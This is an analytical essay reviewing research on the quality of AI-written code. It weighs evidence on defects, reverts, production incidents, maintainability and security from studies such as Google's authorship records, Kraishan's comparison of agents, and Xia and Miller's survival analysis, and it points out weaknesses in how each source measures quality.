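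GitHub's own totals are larger but harder to interpret. Malo and colleagues report that GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. Some of these accounts are inactive, and the totals don't identify the owners' jobs. Many private tools are never uploaded to GitHub.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the best evidence on how well newcomers do. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model inferred the user's occupation from the transcript in about 70% of sessions. Software workers were the largest group, but management, sales and legal workers were the fastest-growing groups outside software. A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and there was hard evidence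 for it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of software workers' sessions and 29% of everyone else's were verified successes.

A user's grasp of the task made more difference to success than their job did. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or better. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can be rated an expert without knowing the programming language.

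If this held for defects too, the gap between professionals and amateurs would be far narrower than in the invented example, and a growing share of amateurs would lower the average less. But a successful session can still leave faults in the code. Someone who can't read the code is less likely to notice a security hole and may confirm that the program works. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, did not track the code after the sessions.

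None of these sources gives the share of new code that non-programmers write, so the effect of their code on the average could be small or could outweigh AI's effect on professional code.

### Weighting by use

Both worked examples give every line equal weight, although a fault in a library that thousands of programs depend on does more harm than one in a script that one person runs. Suppose one popular program has 10,000 users and 1 fault, and 100 private scripts have one user and 8 faults each. The average is about 7.9 faults per program, but about 1.1 if each program is weighted by its number of users. If AI halves the faults in each script to 4 and doubles those in the popular program to 2, the unweighted average falls to about 4.0, while the weighted average rises to about 2.0.

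Most of the extra software seems to be little used. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them, and we can't tell from the data which is true.

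*AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects* (Goedecke, 2026) is more positive about roughly the same period. Goedecke, an engineer at GitHub, compared about twenty sources, such as plugin directories and game-mod sites, before and after 2025. The number of new projects grew 2- to 20-fold and the number of modestly successful ones roughly doubled, but the number of hugely successful ones did not really grow, apart from AI tools. Both findings can be true because a few hits account for much of the use in an app store, so doubling the number of small successes barely changes total use.

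So the flood of new projects could lower the quality of the average program while hardly affecting the average user, who mostly relies on established products. The quality of those products depends on what AI does inside existing codebases. Averages per line have the opposite weakness, since a single large unfinished project can dominate them. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other commercial programs with heavy use of agents. It reached 2.6 million lines in 12 days of public development, more than the team in the first example would write in ten years with AI. The median application was 50% ready for real work, according to the suite's own roadmaps.

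### An average for each purpose

A manager who wants to know whether AI has helped should compare the same product before and after, using defects per feature delivered, or per change of similar size if nobody counts features. Including other teams or new kinds of work brings back the problem of changing authors. The total number of defects also matters, because it is a better guide than any average to how many people it takes to fix 12 defects a month instead of 5. Defect density is the least useful of these measures for a manager, since agents can lower it by writing more lines.

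Users need to know how often software fails while they are using it, and how badly, not how many lines or changes went into it. The right average for them is therefore failures per hour of use or per task. If a team doubles both its features and its defects, a user who needs only the old features may be no worse off, provided the new defects affect only the new features.

An average that reflects quality for society should include amateurs' code and weight each fault by how many people it affects and how much harm it does. A broken script for sorting one person's photographs would count for very little, but a flaw in a widely used encryption library might outweigh a million such scripts. Society also gains from software that would not otherwise exist. The team in the first example shipped 7 more defects and 100 more changes, and an average of defects can't show whether those changes were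 worth having.

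## Whether AI-written code fails more often in use

Users mostly notice code quality when software fails, so failures in use are the most direct test of external quality. Testing AI-written code this way requires knowing which lines a model wrote, and few organisations record that as the code is written. Google does, and its records provide some of the best evidence on the question.

### Google's authorship records

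Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, followed 3.52 million changes that developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. This is the study LeadDev described, in which reviewers objected more often to AI-generated changes. The paper doesn't name the company, but the team works at Google, which sells AI models and coding tools. The company's editing tools logged whether a person or an AI feature wrote each byte of code, and the team matched these logs to the lines developers submitted. Over the year, AI's share of code with a known author rose from 29% to 69%.

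The detailed comparison covers 10.46 million lines of C++. Static analysis tools checked the submitted code, and the team split each warning between AI and people according to who wrote the flagged lines. The table shows warnings per thousand lines of AI-written code, divided by the same rate for human-written code from the same year.

| Kind of warning | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
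| Efficiency and use of resources | 1.23 |
| Maintainability and readability | 1.08 |
| Outdated language features and functions | 1.04 |
| Correctness and safety | 0.94 |
| Company policy, portability and fit with the environment | 0.92 |

Correctness and safety warnings are the most directly related to failures, and AI-written code had 6% fewer of them than human code. It had 29% fewer warnings about managing memory but 25% more about converting between number types. About nine in ten warnings in this group concerned wrong calls to other functions, and AI-written code had 7% fewer of those.

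Because a warning does not always mean a failure, Tran and colleagues also looked at what happened to each change. AI-generated changes failed to build, meaning that the tools could not turn them into a working program, about 1.3 times as often as human ones. Sanitizers, which check a running program for errors such as reading memory it has already released, also reported errors about 1.3 times as often. Once changes were in the shared code, however, developers reverted AI-generated ones only about 0.9 times as often as human ones. Tran and colleagues infer that automated checks and reviewers catch the worst faults before or during release. That is a reasonable reading, although they also call the two build failure rates "comparable" despite the 30% difference.

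These ratios for builds, reviews and reverts are unadjusted, and the AI-generated changes were longer, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human changes. Reviewers opened 1.92 times as many blocking threads (objections that the author must settle before submitting) on the AI-generated changes and left 1.39 times as many comments. Since the typical AI-generated change was 2.7 times as long, reviewers probably raised fewer objections per line. A longer change also has more places where the build can fail.

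If Houck is right that large changes are harder to undo, the difference in size may make AI look better on reverts than it is. AI-generated changes also contained more new code (a median of 83%, against 60% for people). Other parts of a product rely less on new code than on old, so a fault in new code may do less damage and give nobody a reason to revert it. The ratio of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code is more reliable than human code, but better evidence that it isn't much less reliable at a company with Google's tests and reviewers.

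The clearest drawback of AI-written code was that its processor and memory use grew more over time. The team tracked functions written mostly by AI and functions typed mostly by people, comparing those with similar amounts of editing. By early 2026, processor use had grown to 1.31 times its starting level for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the human ones, a gap of about 5%. Memory use had grown to 1.36 and 1.25 times its starting level, respectively, which the team reports as a gap of about 8%. These figures allow for the overall growth of each application.

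One possible reason is that the AI-written C++ contained about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to shared libraries that specialists have already tuned for speed. It also drew 39% more warnings about needless copying and memory allocation. For example, a C++ function that has finished with a long list can hand over the list itself, or it can copy every item and discard the original. Both give the right answer, so tests pass either way, but copying takes more time and memory. The team found no clear link between the length of reviews and whether inefficient code survived.

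Telling a model what to avoid helped a little. Tran and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite 50 C++ functions, each of which had at least one efficiency warning. The rewritten functions averaged 1.26 warnings with only the basic instructions and 1.12 when the prompt named the kinds of inefficiency to avoid.

Nobody outside Google can verify the underlying data. The data also did not identify which model wrote which code, so the results mix early completion tools with the agents of 2026. Google checks its code unusually thoroughly, and on a team with few tests, the errors behind the extra build failures might reach users.

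### Five agents in public projects

Public projects vary much more than Google's, and some agents label their work there. Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in GitHub projects that at least 100 users had bookmarked. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. Kraishan searched the 90 days after each merge for signs of a revert.

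| Author | PRs opened | Share merged | Share of merged PRs reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |

Of the five agents, only Codex, with a lower revert rate than people, and Devin, with a higher one, showed a statistically significant difference. The pooled revert rate for all five is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but without Codex it is about 13.0%, a little above the human rate. An average for "AI agents" in this period therefore depends mostly on how much of the sample is Codex.

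The differences in revert rates between agents may come as much from the tasks people chose to give them as from the quality of their code. If Codex users mostly asked for small, well-defined fixes, Codex would have a low revert rate even if its code were ordinary. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the median PR was 63 lines for Codex, 61 for Devin and 52 for people, but a 60-line correction to a manual is safer than a 60-line change to a payment system.

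The human and agent PRs also came from partly different projects. Kraishan took the human PRs from 810 projects in which agents had also worked, but those projects contained only 9,750 agent PRs. The revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756 PRs, so many of those must come from projects outside the human baseline. Some projects revert PRs far more readily than others, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the quality of the agents' work.

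Kraishan's method of detecting reverts is also a problem. For each merged PR, it searched later commits to only the file that the PR had changed most, and flagged those whose messages looked like reverts. This would miss a bad change that a developer rewrote without mentioning a revert. The method also seems to count reverts of other people's changes to the same file, which could make a PR that touched a busy file look worse than it was. This may partly explain why the human rate is as high as 11.5%.

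The revert rates cover only the PRs that maintainers merged, which were fewer than half of Copilot's and just over half of Devin's. The rest included PRs that maintainers judged too poor or didn't want. Copilot's merged PRs were reverted about as often as people's, but maintainers had rejected or ignored a much larger share of Copilot's PRs than of people's.

### Short programs in the laboratory

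Laboratory studies avoid the problem of task choice by giving a model the same task that a person has already done. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) used 507,044 Python and Java functions that people had published on GitHub, each with a docstring, a short description of what the function does. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote their own version from that description. Static analysis tools checked every version, and a function counted as defective if it drew at least one warning.

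| Author | Python functions with a warning | Java functions with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% |

The results are mixed. ChatGPT did much better than people in Python and about the same in Java, while Qwen did worse than people in Python and better in Java. With half a million tasks, chance can't explain differences this large, but a smaller study could have reached a different conclusion depending on which model and language it tested.

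These warnings may also have little to do with failure. Nearly half of the warnings on human Python code were for a single habit, reaching into parts of an object that its author had marked as internal. Cotroneo and colleagues note that experienced projects often do this on purpose. Without that rule, the human Python code had about 227,000 warnings, not far above ChatGPT's 185,000. The models' most common fault in Python was an unused argument, an input that the function accepts and then ignores. It can be a sign of a real mistake, as when a shipping function ignores the parcel's weight, but it can also be harmless. Nobody ran any of the functions, so the study doesn't show whether the human or AI versions gave the right answer more often.

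The study also compares code at different stages. The human functions came from popular public projects, where people had often reviewed, used and corrected them. The models' functions were first drafts, generated without access to the project. About 7% of DeepSeek-Coder's Python functions and 16% of its Java functions were missing or had invalid syntax. These couldn't fail in use, because the programmer would see at once that they didn't run and would ask the model again or write them by hand.

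Because of this kind of selection, code from the source with more faulty drafts can fail less often in use. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes drafted by a model are faulty, against 15 of every 100 drafted by people. The model's mistakes are mostly crude, so the build, the tests and the reviewers catch 24 of them. People's mistakes are subtler, and the same checks catch only 6. Of the 76 AI-generated changes that go into use, 6 are faulty, or about 8%. Of the 94 human changes, 9 are faulty, or nearly 10%. Google's figures follow this pattern, with more build failures and fewer reverts for AI-generated changes.

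The reversal depends on the model's mistakes being easier to catch, which may not hold for long. Faros argues that they are harder to catch, because AI-written code is well named and matches the style around it, so its logical errors are hard to see. If a model stopped inventing functions but still misunderstood the task, fewer faulty changes would reach review, but reviewers would miss a larger share of them. Laboratory studies of raw output are useful for comparing models, but they can't show how often code fails after a team has tested and reviewed it. The trials by GitHub and ANZ Bank, in which Copilot users did better on short exercises, also ended before that stage.

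### What vendors report about incidents

An incident is an event, such as an outage, that disrupts a live service and needs a response. Companies that sell monitoring and measurement software have published most of the recent figures on incidents, and most of those figures point to a rise.

Faros measured the activity of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most. The low-AI quarters were usually earlier, since AI use has been rising. In the high-AI quarters, monthly incidents were 57.9% higher, bugs per PR 28.7% higher and incidents per PR 242.7% higher.

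The 243% rise in incidents per PR is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Faros also reports that merged PRs per developer rose by 16.2%. If a team's incidents rise by 58% and its PRs by 16%, its incidents per PR rise by about 36%. A 243% rise would require its PRs to fall by more than half. Faros may have drawn the figures from different groups of teams, or averaged percentages that were enormous for teams with very few incidents at the start. For example, if one team goes from 1 incident per 100 PRs to 5 and another from 20 to 18, the average rise is 195%, although the two teams together had only about 10% more incidents.

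The report says the probability of an incident per merged PR has more than tripled, but the post *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash* calls this figure "a ratio, not a probability" and adds that not every incident traces back to the latest merge.

The rise in bugs per PR looks sounder, but PRs were also 51.3% longer in the high-AI quarters. If both figures describe the same teams, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros says it hasn't yet tested whether the increases remain after adjusting for PR size. The results also seem to depend heavily on the sample. In Faros' 2025 data, AI use was associated with 98% more merged PRs and 9% more bugs per developer. A year later, with a different mix of customers, the figures were 16% and 54%. Faros also sells the measurement platform it recommends for investigating such problems. Still, it counted events in the teams' own systems instead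 of asking for opinions, and the rise in monthly incidents is the most useful vendor figure because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts PRs.

DX, which also sells measurement tools, reports more mixed results. *AI-assisted engineering* (Reock, 2026) found that some customers' change failure rates had risen by almost 2 percentage points as AI use increased, while other customers had clearly improved. From DX's benchmark of 4%, a 2-point rise would mean 50% more failures for the same number of releases. *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, Reock's report on the following quarter, found changes of up to 3 points in either direction across more than 500 organisations. Recovery from failed releases was also tending to take longer. DX compares its customers only with their own past and with one another.

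Chance could produce some of these swings. If a company makes 50 releases a quarter and each has a 4% risk of failing, it will have between zero and four failures in about 95% of quarters, so its measured failure rate can move between 0% and 8% with no change in quality. Reock says that the rates were already volatile before AI and that AI has made the swings larger. Chance may not explain all of them, because most groups of customers were releasing more often, which should have made their rates steadier. But if some companies got worse by 3 points and others got better by 3, the figures are weak evidence about the average.

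Surveys of managers give the most dramatic numbers but the weakest evidence. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 American managers with a say in buying software. While 94% rated AI-generated code higher than human code, 78% said that production incidents had increased over the past year, and 82% had seen at least one production problem from AI-generated code in six months. New Relic concludes that AI-generated code looks better in review but performs worse once it is running. The company sells software for monitoring running programs and describes this gap as a "strategic opening" for its industry.

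The managers' answers don't establish such a gap. New Relic asked whether the number of incidents had gone up, not whether AI-written code had caused them or whether they had grown faster than releases. New Relic also says AI-generated code has about 1.7 times as many "critical runtime issues", citing CodeRabbit's comparison, which didn't cover code in use.

Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it. The survey had no comparison group for human code. A large company whose developers wrote everything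 by hand would probably also have had an incident linked to human code in six months. Where AI writes half of the code, it would be involved in many incidents even if it were as reliable as people.

### How reverts can fall while incidents rise

Google found fewer reverts for AI-generated changes, while Faros found more incidents on teams that use more AI. Both can be right, partly because reverts and incidents are different events, and teams often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. A fault may also surface too late for anyone to consider reverting. For example, a function that copies its data needlessly may work for months and then exhaust a server's memory on the busiest day of the year. Sometimes no single change is at fault, because two changes can each pass every test and still fail together.

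Google reported reverts as a rate, while Faros' firmest figure is a total, so incidents can rise with the number of changes even if each change is safer. The companies differ too. Google requires reviews and runs extensive automated checks, whereas Faros found 31.3% more PRs merged without any review in the high-AI quarters.

AI might also raise the failure rate of code that people write. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause incidents. A year later, developers write 600 changes a month by hand and agents write 1,000. The reviewers can't keep up, so they miss more faults in everyone's work. Now 3% of the human changes and 2.7% of the AI-generated ones cause incidents. The AI-generated changes fail 0.9 times as often as the human ones, but incidents have risen from 20 a month to 45, and the rate per change has risen from 2% to 2.8%.

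A comparison of AI-generated and human changes from the same month would show the AI code to be slightly more reliable, but a comparison of the two years would show that failures had become more common since the company adopted AI, in line with DORA's link between AI use and instability. The Google and Kraishan studies compare authors within the same period, so they would miss a decline that affected everybody. Faros compares a team with its own past and could detect such a decline, but the decline couldn't be separated from other things that changed over the two years, such as more users or better recording of incidents.

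The earlier year matters most for a comparison with human developers of the past, but Google's authorship records don't go back that far. They begin in March 2025, and in April AI was already writing 29% of the code.

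## Whether AI-written code is harder to change later

Reverts and incidents measure how well code works, but a program can run for years without an incident and still be hard to change. One experiment timed developers as they changed AI-assisted code that was new to them, and other studies followed public projects for months to see what happened to the code. The experiment found no harm from AI, but most of the project studies found some.

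### An experiment with inherited code

Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The participants worked on a Java web application for finding recipes, about 2,500 lines long. In the first phase, 76 people extended its search to account for time, 39 of them with AI assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other people each received one of these extended versions at random and, working without AI, extended the search again to account for cost.

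| Second-phase result | Inherited AI-assisted code (40 people) | Inherited code written without AI (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 37-minute gap runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the result is compatible with AI-assisted code taking about a fifth longer to change. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the 75 they had, that chance was about 57%, and the chance of detecting a small effect was 17%.

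The times are rough. Almost half of the 151 participants took breaks, so the team replaced many recorded times with participants' own estimates to the nearest half hour. Only a third of those assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If people who inherited the worst code gave up more often, the results would understate how hard that code was to change, though the two groups ended up nearly equal in size.

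People who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complex function more complex in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for people who inherited code written without AI. But they were also more likely to remove such a function's complexity (20% against 9%), and less likely to write functions that pass around many separate numbers and pieces of text. These differences roughly cancelled out in the CodeHealth score.

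The median AI user added 123 lines of code, compared with 166 for those working without AI. But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, making the application nearly twice as large or more. One of them added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a library for styling web pages, and got the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase. Borg and colleagues point out that a larger codebase takes more effort to maintain even if each file is easy to read.

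The experiment is good evidence that AI-assisted code was not dramatically harder to change, but it covers only one small application and one later change. Some participants found the change trivial, and one said the coding itself had probably taken less than five minutes. The experiment also predates the wide use of coding agents, and a single change is not enough to show whether small flaws accumulate.

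### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of build-up in public GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent. Teams can store instructions for the AI in a file with a recognisable name, so the date that file first appeared shows roughly when a team started using the agent. The study matched 806 such projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 projects in the same programming languages that had similar recent activity but never added the file.

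They compared the two groups with a method called difference-in-differences, which works in three steps:

1. Measure how much an adopter changed. Suppose a project had 200 static-analysis warnings before it adopted Cursor and 300 six months later, a rise of 100.
2. Measure how much a similar non-adopter changed over the same months. Suppose it went from 180 warnings to 210, a rise of 30.
3. Subtract one change from the other. The estimated effect of Cursor is 70 extra warnings.

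The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both projects equally, such as a new version of a popular library that sets off warnings everywhere. The projects can also start at different levels. The real projects adopted Cursor in different months, so He and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how each one would have turned out without it, then subtracted that prediction from the actual result.

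The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had adopted Cursor. No one can test this directly, but the groups did follow similar trends in the months before adoption. The assumption would still fail if teams tended to adopt Cursor just as they began a large new version, because their code would have grown anyway.

Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The rise in problems lasted, with warnings averaging 30.3% and code complexity 41.6% above expected levels over the period after adoption. Duplication rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant, so the study provides little evidence that AI fills projects with copied code.

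The complexity measure adds points for each branch or loop, and more when one sits inside another. By its rules, the repeated shipping function would score 9 and the table version 1. Because He and colleagues added up the points and the warnings for the whole codebase, a project that grew by 30% with code of the same quality would show about 30% more of both.

A second model, which tracked how each project's size, speed and quality affected one another from month to month, suggests that growth explains most of the result. After adjusting for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher instead of 42%. How much growth explains is uncertain, because He and colleagues say their first model had already adjusted for lines of code, which makes it hard to see why the two results differ so much. The remaining 9% is the study's best evidence that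 the code itself was more complicated, and not just that there was more of it.

The second model also estimates how much the accumulated problems slow a team down. Its coefficients imply that developers add about 39% fewer lines the following month when a project's complexity doubles, and about 33% fewer when its warnings double. (The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which don't match the coefficients.) For a project whose complexity rose by 42%, the reduction would be about 22%.

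That is a substantial slowdown, but not enough to explain why the early gain in speed vanished. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel out Cursor's direct boost. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using the tool. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's instruction file, which suggests they were still using it, the projects kept some of their extra speed. Lines added are also a doubtful measure of speed, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few.

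Nearly half of the adopters showed signs of using other AI tools such as Copilot, and some of the non-adopters probably used them too. The estimates therefore describe what happened when teams moved to an early agent from whatever they were using before, which may have included AI.

### Counting what AI commits leave behind

Whole-project totals can't show which problems came from AI, so Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined individual commits in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,600 commits signed or co-signed by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysis on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted a problem as introduced by AI if it was new and was on a changed line. They then checked whether each of these problems remained in the latest version of the project.

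The study found 484,366 introduced issues, 89.3% of them code smells. The most common was code that catches every kind of error at once, which is similar to the error suppression GitClear criticizes. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, and those commits averaged more than 17 each. Of the issues the team could track, about 105,000 (22.7%) were still present.

These figures can't show whether AI leaves more debt than people do, because Liu and colleagues did not count the issues in human commits from the same projects. They reasonably argue that developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human group would include AI-assisted code. The AI figures would compare well if, for example, people introduced issues in 15% of their commits and 40% of those issues survived, but badly if the human figures were 5% and 10%. Human-written faults can certainly last, as the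 Linux studies found, although those faults were more serious than most code smells.

Researchers could build a rough baseline despite hidden AI use in code counted as human-written. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, took files whose comments credit an AI tool and paired them with human-written files from the same project, in the same language and of similar length where possible. As in CodeRabbit's comparison, hidden AI use would usually shrink the difference between the groups, so any remaining difference would be worth taking seriously.

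Liu and colleagues also compared the problems that AI commits introduced with the existing problems they removed, which requires no human comparison group. The commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, slightly reducing the total. For both security problems and errors that could make a program fail, they introduced more than they fixed.

The counting rule makes AI look slightly better than it is. A new issue counts as introduced only if it is on a line the commit changed, but an old issue counts as fixed whenever it is gone afterwards, even if the agent just deleted the code around it. Still, the near balance between code smells introduced and fixed suggests that agents remove some problems as well as adding them.

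The survival figure is also hard to interpret. If developers were steadily working through the debt, a much smaller share of older issues should remain. Yet 22.8% of the issues more than nine months old were still there, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. Developers may remove most issues within weeks, often by rewriting or deleting the code, and never get round to the rest. In the researchers' hand-checked sample, about 86% of the reported issues were real and the survival label was right about 85% of the time.

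### Who does the extra work

Even if the code that enters a project is as good as before, someone may have to spend more time getting it to that standard. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines how Copilot changed the division of work in open-source projects that Microsoft owns. When Copilot appeared as a limited preview in June 2021, GitHub endorsed it for five languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not for others such as C++ and Java. Xu and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, using difference-in-differences to compare 1,660 projects in the endorsed languages with 1,095 in the others from July 2020 to July 2022.

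Activity rose in the endorsed languages, mostly because of occasional contributors. The least active of them made 43.5% more commits. The core contributors, the quarter most active before Copilot, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests needed 2.4% more follow-up commits before the project accepted them, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of technical debt.

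That last step is questionable because follow-up commits show that reviewers asked for changes before the code was merged, so the debt may never have reached the project. The 2.4% rise is also small, and more patient reviewers would produce the same figure. The shift in core contributors' time is more worrying because they know the code best. When they write less code and spend more time checking it, the project may lose some of its ability to make difficult changes.

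The data identify contributors who worked in a language Copilot supported, but not whether they used it. Access during the preview went mainly to Microsoft and GitHub employees and some maintainers of popular projects, so the occasional contributors behind the increase may not have had it. Copilot was also a first-generation completion tool at the time. Agents can now do some of the reviewing and tidying, which might relieve core contributors, but agents can also send those contributors far more pull requests than Copilot's users did in 2021.

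### How long lines last

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, have the most direct evidence on what happens to agents' code after it is added to a project. They followed every line that agents and people added to 182 active open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded whether and when a later commit changed or deleted it, and what that commit was for.

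The study used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to compare how long patients live. This method can include lines that were still unchanged when the study ended, even though nobody knows yet how long they will last. The main result is a hazard ratio, the rate at which agents' unchanged lines get changed divided by the same rate for human lines. If developers change 10 of every 1,000 unchanged human lines in a given week, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means they change about 15 of every 1,000 unchanged agent lines.

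For changes of all kinds, agents' lines lasted about as long as people's. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which was not statistically significant. But in some projects agents' code changed much faster than human code, and in others much more slowly.

Like churn, this overall rate counts harmless rewriting along with repairs. When Xia and Miller looked only at corrective changes, which fix bugs or security problems or undo earlier changes, the hazard ratio was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents' lines were less likely to change for reasons such as formatting, which is how the totals could be so similar.

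The corrective result is barely statistically significant and depends on sorting lines and commits correctly. Xia and Miller identified agents' commits by their signatures, so some lines counted as human probably came from AI, which would make the true gap larger. On the other hand, agents may get more of the kind of work that needs fixing afterwards. The comparison was within each project and adjusted for file type, but not for task difficulty.

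Other researchers have found that agents' code lasts longer. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), developers had changed 28.0% of agents' lines by the end of the study, compared with 34.5% of human lines in the same projects. Durability is no better than churn as a measure of quality, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the result can depend on how researchers measure it. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) found that a line's median life fell from 3.0 years to 1.3 when moved and rewritten lines counted as dead.

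Xia and Miller also looked at whole projects month by month. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a fix were about 8% higher. In a project where 20% of commits were fixes, that would raise the share to about 21%. The increase was similar for commits by people alone, so it didn't come only from agents fixing their own code. Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents, and people made the rest.

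### Why the experiment and the field studies differ

In the experiment, everyone built the same feature, so AI could change how the code was written but not how much software there was to maintain. In practice, developers who adopt AI tend to write more code. Suppose a team spends 10 hours a month maintaining every 10,000 lines, and it starts the year with 50,000 lines. If it adds 10,000 lines by hand, it ends the year with 60 hours of maintenance a month. If it adds 30,000 lines with AI, it ends with 80 hours, a third more, even though each line is as easy to maintain as before.

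Xia and Miller compared rates per line, so the volume of agent-written code can't by itself explain why bug fixes changed a larger share of it. At their rates, bug fixes would change 270 of the 10,000 handwritten lines within six months and 1,200 of the 30,000 that agents wrote. If agents' lines needed fixing only as often as human ones, bug fixes would change 810 of them. So of the 930 extra corrected lines, 540 would come from writing more code and 390 from the higher rate.

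Borg and colleagues would have missed most of that difference because they passed on only code that had met the first phase's acceptance tests, so the people in the second phase rarely inherited a broken feature. In their study, working AI-assisted code was about as easy to extend as working human code. Xia and Miller's result suggests that agents' code more often turns out not to work. Both can be true, and a team could respond by improving its tests instead of rewriting its code.

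The kind of tool matters too. People in the first phase of the experiment mostly used completion and chat tools on a small application they could read in full. Agents in the field work on large projects, where the same rule may be in several places and it is easier to miss one. Volunteers in the experiment may also have been more careful with AI than busy maintainers are.

The evidence that AI-written code is harder to change, line for line, is weak. There is better evidence that projects which adopt AI end up with more code to maintain and more fixing to do. The extra upkeep is a normal part of having a larger product if the added code provides features that users wanted, but it is wasted work if the code is only a wordier way of providing the same features.

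To separate these cases, researchers would need to compare code with the same features, as Borg and colleagues did, but follow it through many changes. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to come close to this in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They will take problem reports that people resolved in mature open-source projects before 2021, when the fixes were almost certainly human work. Three AI models will each get the same report and the code from just before the fix, and write their own version. The researchers will then compare how fast technical debt grows from release to release in the human and AI versions. They expect it to grow faster with AI, but have so far published only their plan.

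Using pre-2021 fixes avoids hidden AI use in the human group, but the models may have seen some of those public fixes in training, which could make them look better than they are. The agent would also start each fix from code that people had maintained until then, so it would never have to work with its own earlier mistakes. Adding up the differences between fixes would show whether agents leave slightly more technical debt each time, but not whether a project gets harder to change after agents have built on their own code for years.

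## Whether AI makes software less secure

A program can work for years and be easy to change while containing a vulnerability, a fault that would let an attacker steal its data. AI models put some vulnerabilities into the code they write and find others that people left in old code. Both raise the number of known vulnerabilities, but finding old ones makes software safer if someone repairs them before attackers use them.

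### Early tests of AI assistants

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University, is the best-known early test. The researchers gave GitHub Copilot 89 unfinished programs in which a careless continuation would create a common vulnerability. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it completed were vulnerable. The study didn't give the same tasks to people, so the result doesn't show whether Copilot was worse than human programmers.

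Two later experiments compared people working with and without AI, and their results differed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related tasks such as encrypting text. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C. Those with an assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others.

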